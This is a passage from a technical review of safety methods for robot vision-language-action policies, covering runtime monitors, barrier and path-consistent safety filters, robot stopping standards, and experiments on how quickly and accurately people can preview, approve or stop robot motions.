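A monitor can also change how much of a chunk the robot executes. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the camera images with the robot's joint readings and recent actions. For example, if the joints have moved but the image has not changed, the camera may have frozen. It also checks the direction, size and smoothness of each proposed chunk, mostly with fixed formulas instead of a trained network.

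Each of these two checks can set a scale factor, λ, and a limit on the number of actions, h. The robot then executes

λ₁ × λ₂ × planned movement, for the first min(h₁, h₂) actions.

If the two checks return scale factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and limits of ten and six actions, the robot executes six movements at 40% of their planned size. The gripper command stays the same. If either check returns a hold, the robot stops moving. This scaling makes sense when actions are small displacements. If they were absolute joint positions, as in ACT, multiplying them by 0.4 would send the arm to a different position.

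Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π0 on 40 simulated Libero tasks, with 2,000 attempts per condition. Success rates were:

| Disturbance | π0 alone | With a shorter execution horizon | With ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Gradual drift in the actions | 83.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| A pattern covering part of the images | 49.3% | 32.4% | 90.3% |

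Executing fewer actions from each chunk, so that the policy replans more often, worked almost as well as ActFovea against drift but made performance worse when the policy kept receiving bad images.

When the camera images froze completely, π0 completed 3% of its attempts and otherwise kept acting on the old image. ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 attempts, after an average of two more small actions. Without the holding mechanism, the robot went on for an average of 259 actions after the software detected the problem.

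These results cover only disturbances that Yu and colleagues had prepared for. For example, the repair for covered images estimates the pattern and subtracts it, so it might not help when a hand or a cloth is in front of the lens. They also say the method does not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

### Watching the robot during execution

A monitor can still use a chunk after the robot has started executing it. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the chunk to choose which part of the scene to watch. It calculates where the chunk will take the gripper and marks that path, with some margin, in the image from a camera above the table. A network predicts how this corridor should look as the robot moves. If something unexpected appears there and stays, the robot pauses, then resumes once the corridor is clear.

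A test of PATCH used 400 short recordings of two real arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup on a rack. PATCH detected 97% of lasting obstructions in the corridor and raised false alarms in 5% of the other recordings. A monitor modelled on an earlier method, FIPER, detected 86% and raised false alarms in 23%. Balanced accuracy was 0.96 for PATCH and 0.82 for the FIPER-style monitor.

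PATCH takes 18.1 ms per image, fast enough to run at every step at 30 Hz. In 20 live trials with each monitor, the robot completed its task 17 times with PATCH and 6 times with the FIPER-style monitor, which often failed to detect that the path was clear again. The robot completed its task 3 times with a monitor based on a vision-language model, which took 2.85 seconds per answer.

However, in some of the recordings where PATCH was supposed to raise no alarm, a hand or towel briefly enters the work area. Ignoring the interruption is correct for finishing the task but may be the wrong response for protecting the person. PATCH also needs a fixed, calibrated camera, and its corridor is accurate only if the robot follows the whole chunk. A π0 robot discards half of each chunk, so part of its corridor would cover a path the arm never takes.

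Contradictions between successive chunks can also reveal a problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that compares the actions in two overlapping chunks at the time steps they share. For π0, the overlap is 25 actions. If the two chunks take different paths around a cup, the robot may hit it. Because a policy can produce different chunks from the same image, Sentinel compares the distributions of possible actions. The alarm threshold is based on successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure.

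A policy can also fail while its actions stay consistent, for example when the robot stands still. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing. This check can be slower because a stalled robot is less urgent than an erratic one. Together, the two parts detected over 97% of failures in tests on simulated and real robots. But a failure counted as detected if the alarm came at any point in the run, so some alarms may have come too late to prevent damage.

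Real-time chunking would probably also hide some of the disagreement between chunks that Sentinel's first part is meant to detect. Some disagreement is correct, because the new chunk should differ from the old one when someone moves the cup.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the VLA's internal features, from both successful and failed runs, to predict how likely the robot is to fail at its task. In tests with OpenVLA, π0 and a variant of π0, it gave the best balance between accuracy and speed of detection among the methods compared, including on tasks it had not been trained on. It needs access to the model's internals, so customers could not add it to a closed model.

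*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, the method behind the rival monitor in the PATCH experiments. FIPER predicts failure when the robot receives a run of unfamiliar observations and the policy's actions are also uncertain. Like Sentinel, it needs no examples of failure. It predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods, but the tests used only single-task policies, not large VLAs.

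Rival developers report less favourable results. Shan and colleagues adapted SAFE's approach to score chunks in advance and tested it on 1,352 new simulated chunks. It caught 78.6% of hazardous chunks and blocked 15.3% of safe ones, while Safe-Guard caught 92.5% and blocked 8.1%. Both this comparison and the one with PATCH used modified versions on problems that the originals were not designed for. A monitor that predicts task failure well may therefore be much less useful for preventing collisions or noticing an obstacle.

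### Harm that no single chunk reveals

Sentinel, SAFE and FIPER are all designed to predict task failure, and Pre-VLA's labels partly measure progress. Task failure overlaps with safety, since a robot that drops a glass has both failed and caused damage. But a robot that hands someone a knife blade first may have completed its task, in which case a monitor that predicts failure would have no basis for flagging the action.

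Some harm also develops over several chunks. A robot might put a glass down too close to the edge of a table, and the glass might tip over after the chunk has ended. In 12 of the 39 trials that still had a hazardous event with Safe-Guard running, the hazard began in an earlier chunk that the monitor had accepted. In 9 of these 12, an object lost its support.

Shan and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector, which blocked exactly the chunks that caused a hazard in a replay. Hazardous events still occurred in 5 of 160 trials because earlier chunks had set them up.

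Pre-VLA tries to account for delayed harm by lowering the scores of chunks that came shortly before a collision or drop. The penalty shrinks quickly, from 0.37 points for a chunk that ended three steps earlier to 0.04 for one that ended ten steps earlier, and it is zero after 20 steps, or one second at 20 Hz. If a robot leaves a pan handle sticking out and hits it with its arm a minute later, the chunk that left the handle there gets no penalty.

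Checking the next chunk more carefully does not always solve this problem. Shan and colleagues identified the 12 delayed hazards by replaying each situation with the robot holding still and finding that the hazardous event happened anyway. Blocking the next chunk at that point would not have prevented it.

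## Safety filters and stops that act below the model

Instead of using a learned monitor, a safety filter can check commands geometrically against the measured positions of the robot and nearby obstacles. Learned monitors misjudge some chunks, whereas designers of geometric filters can often prove that the robot will stay within its limits. These proofs depend on assumptions about sensors, motors and timing, and tests on robots show how well those assumptions hold.

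### A speed limit that falls with distance

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a constant times h. The robot may use up its safety margin, but it has to do so more slowly as the margin shrinks. If it starts in a safe position and every command meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

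Suppose a gripper moves straight toward a bottle and has to stay at least 2 cm away. With the gripper D cm from the bottle, h = D − 2. Moving at speed v reduces h at the same rate, so ḣ = −v. If α(h) = 10h, the condition becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ 10 × (D − 2) cm per second.

The filter then sends the allowed command closest to the policy's command. Here, that is the lower of the policy's commanded speed and the limit. In the table, the policy sends a new command every 50 ms, always for 40 cm/s.

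| Time (ms) | Distance (cm) | Speed limit (cm/s) | Policy's command (cm/s) | Corrected command (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 6 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 150 | 3 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 5 | 40 | 5 |

The gripper keeps approaching the 2 cm boundary without crossing it. If something knocks it 0.5 cm past the boundary, the limit becomes −5 cm/s and the filter makes the gripper back away.

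The guarantee depends on frequent checks. A gripper moving at the speed limit would reach the boundary in 100 ms if it didn't slow down, so the filter has to issue a new command before then. The calculation also assumes the arm can slow from 40 to 20 cm/s almost instantly. For a heavier arm, the developer would choose a constant smaller than 10 so that braking starts further from the boundary.

In three dimensions, the filter mainly limits motion toward the obstacle. If the policy commands 40 cm/s toward a flat surface and 30 cm/s along it, a 10 cm/s limit on approach speed reduces the first component to 10 cm/s and leaves the second unchanged. The gripper then veers sideways, which can take it around a bottle but also takes it off the path the policy planned.

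### Barrier filters on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places a barrier filter called AEGIS between π0.5 and the robot. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras measure it. The software then encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids and checks every command at 20 Hz, with each check taking 0.356 ms.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both. In 1,600 simulated attempts on cluttered tables, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. They attribute the remaining collisions to errors in identifying and measuring the obstacle, and to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover.

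Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested both explanations on the same simulated scenes. Extending the filter from the gripper to the wrist and forearm reduced the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. When the filter also received the obstacle's exact shape and position, 14.4% of attempts still had a collision, so perception errors are only part of the problem.

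That filter also does not cover the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how each link will move. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the software sends the policy's original command, so the filter gives no protection in the hardest cases. The benchmark is strict, counting a collision whenever the obstacle shifts by more than 1 mm, even if the robot did not touch it.

Moving obstacles are harder to handle. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, Agarwal's filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share of attempts completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. The obstacles moved at only 5 cm/s, much slower than a person's hand. The filter updates their position every 250 ms and has no term for their speed. In the bottle example, an obstacle approaching at 20 cm/s would lower every limit by 20 cm/s, so at 3 cm the gripper should retreat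 at 10 cm/s instead of advancing at that speed.

A real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without it.

The filter changes about a quarter of all commands, so the chunk is a poor record of what the arm did. The policy receives no information about these changes until its next observation, which may show an unfamiliar situation. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS steer the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and failed to return to its task.

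### Braking along the planned path

The path-consistent safety filter (PACS), which Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, introduced in November 2025, avoids this problem by changing only the robot's speed along its path. It works as follows:

1. The software adds up the joint displacements in the part of the chunk that the robot will execute, which gives a series of positions.
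2. It computes the fastest smooth motion through all of them, within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, it takes the next short piece of this motion and adds a braking motion that stops the robot on the same path.
4. It calculates all the space the robot could occupy during this time and everywhere a person could reach, allowing for the person's maximum speed, sensor delay and measurement error.
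5. If a stop would still be safe, the robot continues. Otherwise it carries out the last braking motion that passed the check.

Suppose a hand can move at up to 2 m/s and the robot needs 100 ms to stop. The hand could cover 20 cm in that time. If it is 30 cm from the robot's path, the robot can continue, but at 15 cm it has to brake. (This ignores sensor delay, which would increase the distance.)

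The proof works by induction. The robot starts with a safe stop available, and at each step it either moves to a state from which another safe stop is available or carries out the stop it already has. The guarantee holds only if the bounds on people's speed and on measurement and tracking errors are correct.

PACS can forbid any contact with a moving robot or allow contact below an energy limit. Römer and colleagues set the limit at 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a hand that the robot might clamp and 0.001 for an eye. For an arm with an effective moving mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

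Earlier filters of this kind accept one target position at a time and plan for the robot to stop there. If the targets come in a chunk, the robot either stops at each one, which is very slow, or skips some and loses fine control. PACS instead plans one motion through all the targets in the chunk.

Römer and colleagues compared these approaches on three simulated tasks while an object moved around the table. Each method had 100 attempts per task.

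| Method | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Standard controller, no filter | 91% |
| PACS motion planning, braking turned off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 69% |
| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 72% |
| One target at a time, no contact allowed | 41% |
| One target at a time, low-energy contact allowed | 44% |
| Control barrier function | 4% |

The success rate was about 70% with or without braking. The drop from 91% to 70% probably comes from converting the policy's gripper movements into joint movements, which introduced small errors. The drop was largest on the task that needed the most precision. Policies that output joint movements directly, as in the real-robot tests, avoid this conversion.

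In tests on a real Franka arm, people took blocks from the table beside the robot in one task and handed blocks to it in another. In a third task, the robot put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. With 30 attempts per setting, average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. The robot broke the safety constraint 56% of the time without the filter and never with it. Violations include states in which too forceful a contact could happen, so the 56% is not a rate of contacts or injuries.

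In the block-sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with PACS and in 43% with a barrier filter, which often pushed the arm into positions missing from the policy's training data. SmolVLA, one of the policies tested, succeeded about as often with PACS as without it when taking blocks from a person's hand.

PACS preserves performance partly because the policies receive camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so slowing or stopping the arm does not give them unusual inputs. It also helps that the obstacles eventually move away. If a bottle blocked the path, a robot using PACS would wait indefinitely, whereas a barrier filter might steer it around the bottle. A robot that works among both people and clutter may therefore need a way to replan as well as a filter that brakes.

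PACS also makes a chunk more useful to a reviewer, because the robot either follows the approved path or stops on it, and only the timing changes. A barrier filter can move the arm onto a route that the reviewer never approved.

### Checking once per chunk

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, describe a barrier filter that corrects a whole chunk at once. They argue that correcting each action separately can make the arm jitter. Their software looks for a new chunk that minimises the sum of

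- the squared changes to the policy's actions,
- λ times the squared differences between consecutive actions, which keeps the motion smooth, and
- ρ times the total slack, Σξ_k.

For every step k, the new chunk has to satisfy

h_(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h_k − ξ_k, with ξ_k ≥ 0,

where h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. With γ = 0.5, the robot may use up half of its remaining margin at each step, as the gripper in the table does once it reaches the speed limit. The slack ξ_k lets the robot break this rule at a cost. If avoiding the obstacle would require a large enough change to the chunk, the cheapest solution may be to go too close, so the filter discourages collisions without ruling them out.

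Cui and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot running π0, which had to put a bowl on a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter, but went around it and completed the task when the filter was on. They don't report the number of trials, a success rate or any jitter measurements, so the test shows only that the method can work.

The filter is a small addition to LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks that test whether models grasp objects safely, work safely beside a simulated person, avoid clutter, avoid hands holding objects, and refuse dangerous instructions. In the physical tasks, any violation ends the attempt as a failure. The best of eight VLAs, π0.5, succeeded in 51 to 59% of attempts around hands holding objects, and π0 in less than 5%, even after training on collision-free demonstrations.

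A filter can also act while the model is still generating the chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) predicts the robot's path from a half-finished chunk, corrects it if a collision is likely, and lets the remaining refinement steps adapt to the correction. On the benchmark that AEGIS uses, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and completed the task in 81.6%. Both rates were higher than those of a barrier filter that corrected single actions.

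Looking ahead this way helps the robot start a detour early, but the check uses only the information available when the chunk began. If π0 executes half a second of motion after a single check, a hand moving at 2 m/s could travel a metre before the next one. With a check at every 20 ms control step, it could travel 4 cm, and with a check every millisecond, 2 mm.

PACS uses both the chunk's timescale and the safety filter's faster one. In its real-robot tests, each chunk supplied a path for 200 ms, during which the filter could check about 200 times whether the robot could still stop safely. The safety guarantee comes from repeating this check along the chunk's path.

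### What a veto does to the robot

Blocking a chunk does not by itself stop a robot. An arm that follows position targets will hold the last one it received, but an arm that follows velocity commands may keep moving until it receives a command of zero. If the commands are motor torques, zero torque can let the arm fall. Braking also takes time and distance. An arm moving at 50 cm/s that decelerates at 2.5 m/s² needs 200 ms and 5 cm to stop, so blocking a chunk 20 ms before contact is too late to prevent the collision.

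Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of robot arms, describes three standard ways to stop:

| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot loses power at once and brakes as fast as possible, possibly leaving its path |
| 1 | The robot brakes along its path, then loses power |
| 2 | The robot makes a controlled stop and keeps power |

A category 0 stop suits faults in the control system because it does not rely on that system to guide the arm to a halt. But as the arm stops, it can move through space that no filter has checked. The braking motion in PACS is closer to a category 1 or 2 stop.

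Holding still is usually safe for a slow arm with an empty gripper. A robot pouring from a jug has to tilt the jug back, or the liquid will keep flowing. A robot carrying something heavy has to keep its grip while the arm stops. An arm that has pinned someone's hand against a table may need to move away, because holding still would keep the hand trapped. An object that has already lost its support will fall even if the robot holds still, as Shan and colleagues' replays showed.

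A balancing robot needs power and active control to stand, so cutting all power could make it fall on the person a veto was meant to protect. For a humanoid such as the Unitree G1, a veto could instead set the walking speed to zero and hold the arms still while the balance controller keeps running. A developer therefore has to choose a safe response for each situation before letting a person or a program block chunks.

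### Safety standards

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself and has separate requirements for three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, while a protective stop is a safeguarding function that can act automatically, as it did when the arms shook in Black and colleagues' delay experiments. A normal stop lets operators halt the robot without misusing the emergency stop. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, a normal stop should not unintentionally release the load.

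The standard also covers limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance, and monitoring that a stopped robot stays still. It includes the two approaches that PACS uses, which are keeping a moving robot away from people and limiting the force of contact. It sets requirements for how reliably these functions perform and how they detect faults. The experiments with AEGIS and PACS measured collisions, constraint violations and task success, but a manufacturer would also have to show what happens when a sensor or computer fails.

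The 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be verified as collaborative, since safety depends on the tool, the task and the surroundings as well as the arm. An arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife. Part 2 covers complete applications. Both parts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public, so neither covers home robots.

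Standards for balancing robots are less developed. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, says in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the factory robot standard ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively.

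The resulting project, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". Like ISO 10218, it applies only to industrial workplaces.

### Constraints and harmful tasks

All these filters and stops enforce limits on things that sensors can measure, such as distance, speed and force. They do not check whether the task itself is harmful. A robot could pour bleach into someone's drinking glass while keeping 2 cm away from every obstacle and staying below every energy limit. PACS would slow the arm if the person reached for the glass, then let it continue pouring once they moved away.

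AEGIS uses a vision-language model only to choose which object the robot should avoid. That choice can conflict with the task, because a filter that keeps the robot away from a knife also prevents it from putting the knife away. Agarwal therefore limits the method to objects the robot has no reason to touch.

LIBERO-Safety separately tests a model's judgement about tasks by showing it a scene and an instruction and asking whether the action is safe. Cui and colleagues tested two models built for reasoning about robots, which refused 36% and 20% of the most subtle dangerous instructions. A filter that checks distances would catch the rest only if carrying them out also broke one of its limits.

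## Studies of people judging and interrupting robot motion

The main argument for letting people review a robot's motion before it happens is that a person could recognise a harmful task that a safety filter would let through. However, there appears to be no published experiment in which people approved or refused a VLA's action chunks before the robot executed them. In the closest studies, people previewed chunks without having to approve them, predicted collisions from a displayed path, or stopped a machine that was already moving.

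### Previewing chunks while the robot moves

The closest study is *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026). It describes PHIL, a system in which the operator wears a headset that draws the policy's current chunk in the space around a real Franka arm. Two coloured lines show where the gripper's tips will go, and the gap between them shows whether the gripper will be open. Each chunk has 30 actions at 20 Hz, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and a new chunk replaces it every half second.

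In Jiang and colleagues' setup, the policy controls the robot unless the operator holds down a trigger and steers the arm by hand. During a takeover, the headset still shows what the policy would do, and the operator releases the trigger once the displayed motion looks acceptable. Releasing it is the closest the operator comes to approving a chunk. The researchers treat the chunk displayed at that moment as accepted and the earlier ones from the same takeover as rejected, then train the policy to prefer the operator's motion to the rejected chunks.

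The operator has little time to think, because the robot starts each chunk as soon as it arrives and runs the first action at about the moment the operator first sees it. If the preview shows the gripper hitting a pot in 1.2 seconds and the next chunks follow the same plan, the operator has 1.2 seconds to take over. But if a new chunk changes the plan and the mistake comes in its fourth action, the operator has only 150 ms.

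The experiments measured the retrained policies' success rates, but not how quickly or accurately operators judged the previews. A diffusion policy averaged 70.3% success on four tasks with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger, an earlier "human-gated" method in which a person watches the robot without a preview and decides when to take over. A VLA averaged 76.9% on three tasks with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger.

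These comparisons change both the training method and the preview. When Jiang and colleagues trained on both kinds of correction with HG-DAgger's method, the preview raised success on two tasks, lowered it on one and made no difference on the fourth. With PHIL's method, corrections made with a preview worked better on all four tasks, and success at folding a towel rose from 36% to 68%. Each figure comes from 25 attempts. The previews evidently changed what operators did, but this does not establish that operators could reliably tell a bad chunk from a good one.

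According to the same paper, most other methods that train robots on human corrections are reactive, meaning the operator watches the robot and intervenes in response to what it is already doing. Even PHIL, which displays every chunk, lets the robot continue if the operator does nothing. If approval were required, the robot would stop instead.

Other recent studies show people a model's predicted motion for different purposes. *SteerUMI* (2026) also draws predicted paths in a headset, but the wearer uses them as a guide while recording new demonstrations without a robot. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025), participants watched rendered videos of predicted hand motions and judged whether each one matched its instruction. Their task resembled a reviewer's, but no robot had to wait for their judgments.

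### Predicting collisions from a displayed path

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested how well people can judge a motion in advance. They asked 32 people whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Everyone judged the same 14 motions with each of three interfaces:

- In mixed reality, a headset drew the arm's future positions over the real table.
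- On a monitor, participants saw the same drawing inside a 3D scan of the table and could turn the view with a mouse.
- With no preview, they watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

A person who answers "collision" every time will catch every collision, so Rosen and colleagues also calculated a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(share of collisions caught) − z(share of safe motions wrongly flagged),

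where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal distribution. Guessing gives a d′ of 0.

| Interface | Accuracy | d′ | Average time per motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reality | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 s |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 s |
| No preview, with a stop button | 60% | 0.82 | Not comparable |

For someone who favours neither answer, a d′ of 1.79 means catching 81% of collisions and wrongly flagging 19% of safe motions. The monitor was not significantly better than simply watching the arm. Mixed reality saved 7.4 seconds per motion compared with the monitor, a reduction of 38%. (The paper gives 62%, which is the saving as a share of the shorter time.)

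Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of the two displays, so the comparison between them is fair. But the condition without a preview always came first, so participants had already encountered all 14 motions before they used either display. Some of the displays' advantage over watching could therefore come from practice.

Trained reviewers with a newer headset might do better than these novices did in 2017. But the novices' task was easier than reviewing a VLA. The blocks stayed still, the plan never changed, and participants only had to judge whether the arm would touch something, not how hard or why.

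### Stopping an arm that has gone wrong

People react much faster when they only have to notice a fault and press a button. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the total time into three parts,

T = T_perceive + T_decide + T_move.

In a pilot experiment, nine men watched an arm go back and forth to a target and hit a stop button if it went too far. Their average reaction time was about 400 ms when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and 250 ms at 45 cm/s, probably because a fast overrun is easier to see. The arm still travelled further at the higher speed, 10.9 cm compared with 6 cm.

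Moving the hand takes only part of this time. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed 12 men from when a hand left its resting place to when it pressed the button. The averages ranged from 110 to 169 ms, depending on the button's size and position, so a better button can save at most about 60 ms.

A π0 robot that executes 25 actions in half a second would complete 12 to 20 of them in the 250 to 400 ms that an alert person takes to press a stop button. The person could therefore sometimes stop the arm within the chunk that contains the fault, if the fault is obvious from the first action. At 50 cm/s, the arm would travel 12 to 20 cm before the person pressed the button, and then need more distance to brake.

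These times are close to the best possible, because the men in the pilot experiment had practised, knew exactly what fault to look for, and saw it in three of every 20 to 30 movements. Helander and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an arm unexpectedly moved toward the person programming it. Reactions averaged 0.53 seconds, and one two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds. In Rosen and colleagues' condition without a preview, people also had a stop button ready, but they had to work out whether a collision was coming, and they were often wrong.

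### Taking over from an automated car

Researchers have measured interruption far more thoroughly in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. It defines takeover time as the time from an alert or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a π0 robot to execute more than five chunks.

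Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, and much of this range reflects what drivers had to do. In one study, drivers only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, which took 0.87 seconds. In another, a countdown gave drivers 60 seconds to take over, and they took about 20 seconds. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency, so a long takeover time does not always mean the driver was unable to respond sooner.

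Holding a phone or another device also slowed drivers by 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alert with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though only a handful of studies tested this. Response times varied more in conditions where the average was slower (the correlation was 0.82), so designing for the average driver would leave many others too little time.

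Reviews give different estimates of how much alerts shorten takeover time. In Zhang and colleagues' within-study comparisons, alerts cut it by 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and links alerts to a much larger reduction, 64.7%.

A driver may press the brake before understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier reviews, one of which concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, and the other that 10 seconds is adequate. If a runtime monitor alerts a person who is busy with something else, it would be safer for the robot to stop first and let the person work out what happened afterwards. Many robot arms can do this more easily than a car on a motorway can.

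### The cost of approving every chunk

With half a second of motion per chunk, a 60-second task needs 120 approvals. If each approval takes five seconds, as in the earlier example, the task takes about 11 minutes.

Five seconds may be optimistic. At the average times from Rosen and colleagues' experiment, the same task would take about 25 minutes in mixed reality and 40 minutes on a monitor. Those averages are for complete arm movements, however. Half-second pieces might be quicker to check for collisions, or they might take longer because each gives the reviewer less information.

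Accuracy is also a problem. If 1% of chunks are bad, the task contains 1.2 bad chunks on average. A reviewer with the mixed-reality group's sensitivity and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would catch about one of them and reject 22 good ones. Safe-Guard, the learned monitor that blocked 82.0% of hazardous chunks and 5.3% of safe ones, would also catch about one but reject only six good chunks, using a few seconds of computing time. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different motions and defined bad ones differently, but it gives no reason to expect a person to spot collisions in single chunks better than a program.

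### Moving and waiting

People have successfully controlled robots by stopping to check after every move. In the 1960s, researchers preparing for work in space studied how people operate remote-controlled arms when the picture arrives late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement without feedback, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next one.

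Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated this with a more capable arm and a 3.5-second delay, produced by running video tape through two recorders placed apart. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials. All three alternated between moving and waiting without being told to. They could do every task, but took about ten times as long as without the delay.

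Each wait added slightly more than the delay itself, so the total time was roughly

time without delay + number of waits × delay.

A five-second task with 13 waits would take about 50 seconds. The number of waits depended on how much precision the task required. Operators crossed open space in large moves and made many small moves when lining up a peg with a hole.

An operator who moves and waits is free to stop where a check is useful, whereas someone approving chunks with a fixed execution horizon has to respond every half second, even while the arm crosses empty space. The operator also planned the movement and knows what the next picture should show, but a person reviewing a chunk has to work out the model's plan.

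Pausing between moves works only if the scene stays still, as the blocks and pegs did. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, people guiding an arm along a path also began to pause between moves. The researchers then set a pace and a time limit, which prevented the pausing, as a conveyor belt would.

Even when the objects were still, Black's operators had trouble holding the controls steady during the 3.5-second wait, and breathing alone could move the arm noticeably. A robot that holds its own position between approvals avoids this problem.

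### Saving approval for risky motions

Few people would object to a 12-second wait before a robot moves a knife near someone's hand. Waiting for approval is reasonable if the motion is rare, the consequences are serious and the situation allows a delay.

Headset tools for conventional robots already support this kind of approval. With *ERUPT* (2025), a user drags a virtual arm to a goal and asks a motion planner for a path. The user can walk around the preview, check how close the arm will come to obstacles, and send the motion to the real robot. One approval covers a complete movement, and the path does not change after the user sees it. A VLA that predicts a new chunk every half second offers neither advantage, so to approve a risky act, the user would have to approve several chunks in a row or a larger step.

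To identify risky motions, a developer could require approval for every task that involves a blade, or a monitor could send suspicious chunks to a person. At Safe-Guard's error rates, with 1% of chunks bad, the monitor would flag about seven of the 120 chunks in the one-minute task. Reviewing them at 12 seconds each would add about 87 seconds, so the task would take two and a half minutes, compared with 25 minutes if a person reviewed every chunk. But the reviewer would not see the 18% of bad chunks that the monitor missed.

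### When approval becomes routine

Someone who has approved a hundred harmless chunks may approve the next one without looking carefully. None of the experiments above tested this directly. Participants in Rosen and colleagues' study made only 42 judgements each, about a third of the number needed for a one-minute task.

Some evidence on fatigue and repetition comes from other studies. In preliminary tests for the 1970 study, fatigue was the most serious problem when operators performed long, complicated tasks with a delay, so the main experiment used short ones. In the driving studies, people took control about one second faster the second time than the first. Practice can therefore speed up a response, but those drivers were repeating an emergency rather than making a long series of uneventful checks.

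There is also a theoretical reason to expect routine approval, even from an attentive person. Helander and colleagues model the decision to press a stop button with signal detection theory, which treats it as a choice about how much evidence of danger to require. The best policy is to stop the robot when what the person sees is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous motion as from a safe one, where

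β = ((1 − p) / p) × g.

Here p is the share of motions that are dangerous, and g is the harm of wrongly stopping a safe motion divided by the harm of missing a dangerous one. If half of all motions are dangerous and both mistakes are equally harmful, β is 1. If only 1% are dangerous and the mistakes are still equally harmful, β is 99, and the person should let almost every motion continue.

The table applies this to a reviewer of chunks with a d′ of 1.79, when 1% of chunks are bad.

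| Cost of missing a bad chunk, compared with rejecting a good one | Bad chunks caught | Good chunks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 0.03% |
| 10 times as high | 35% | 1.5% |
| 99 times as high | 81% | 19% |

A reviewer who cares about delays as much as accidents would be right, by that standard, to approve nearly everything. Helander and colleagues argue that an employer can change how reviewers weigh the two through instructions and feedback, and that pressure to "keep the line moving" could lead workers to miss real dangers, though they did not measure this effect. They also note that people in experiments tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends, so real reviewers might reject more chunks than the first two rows suggest.

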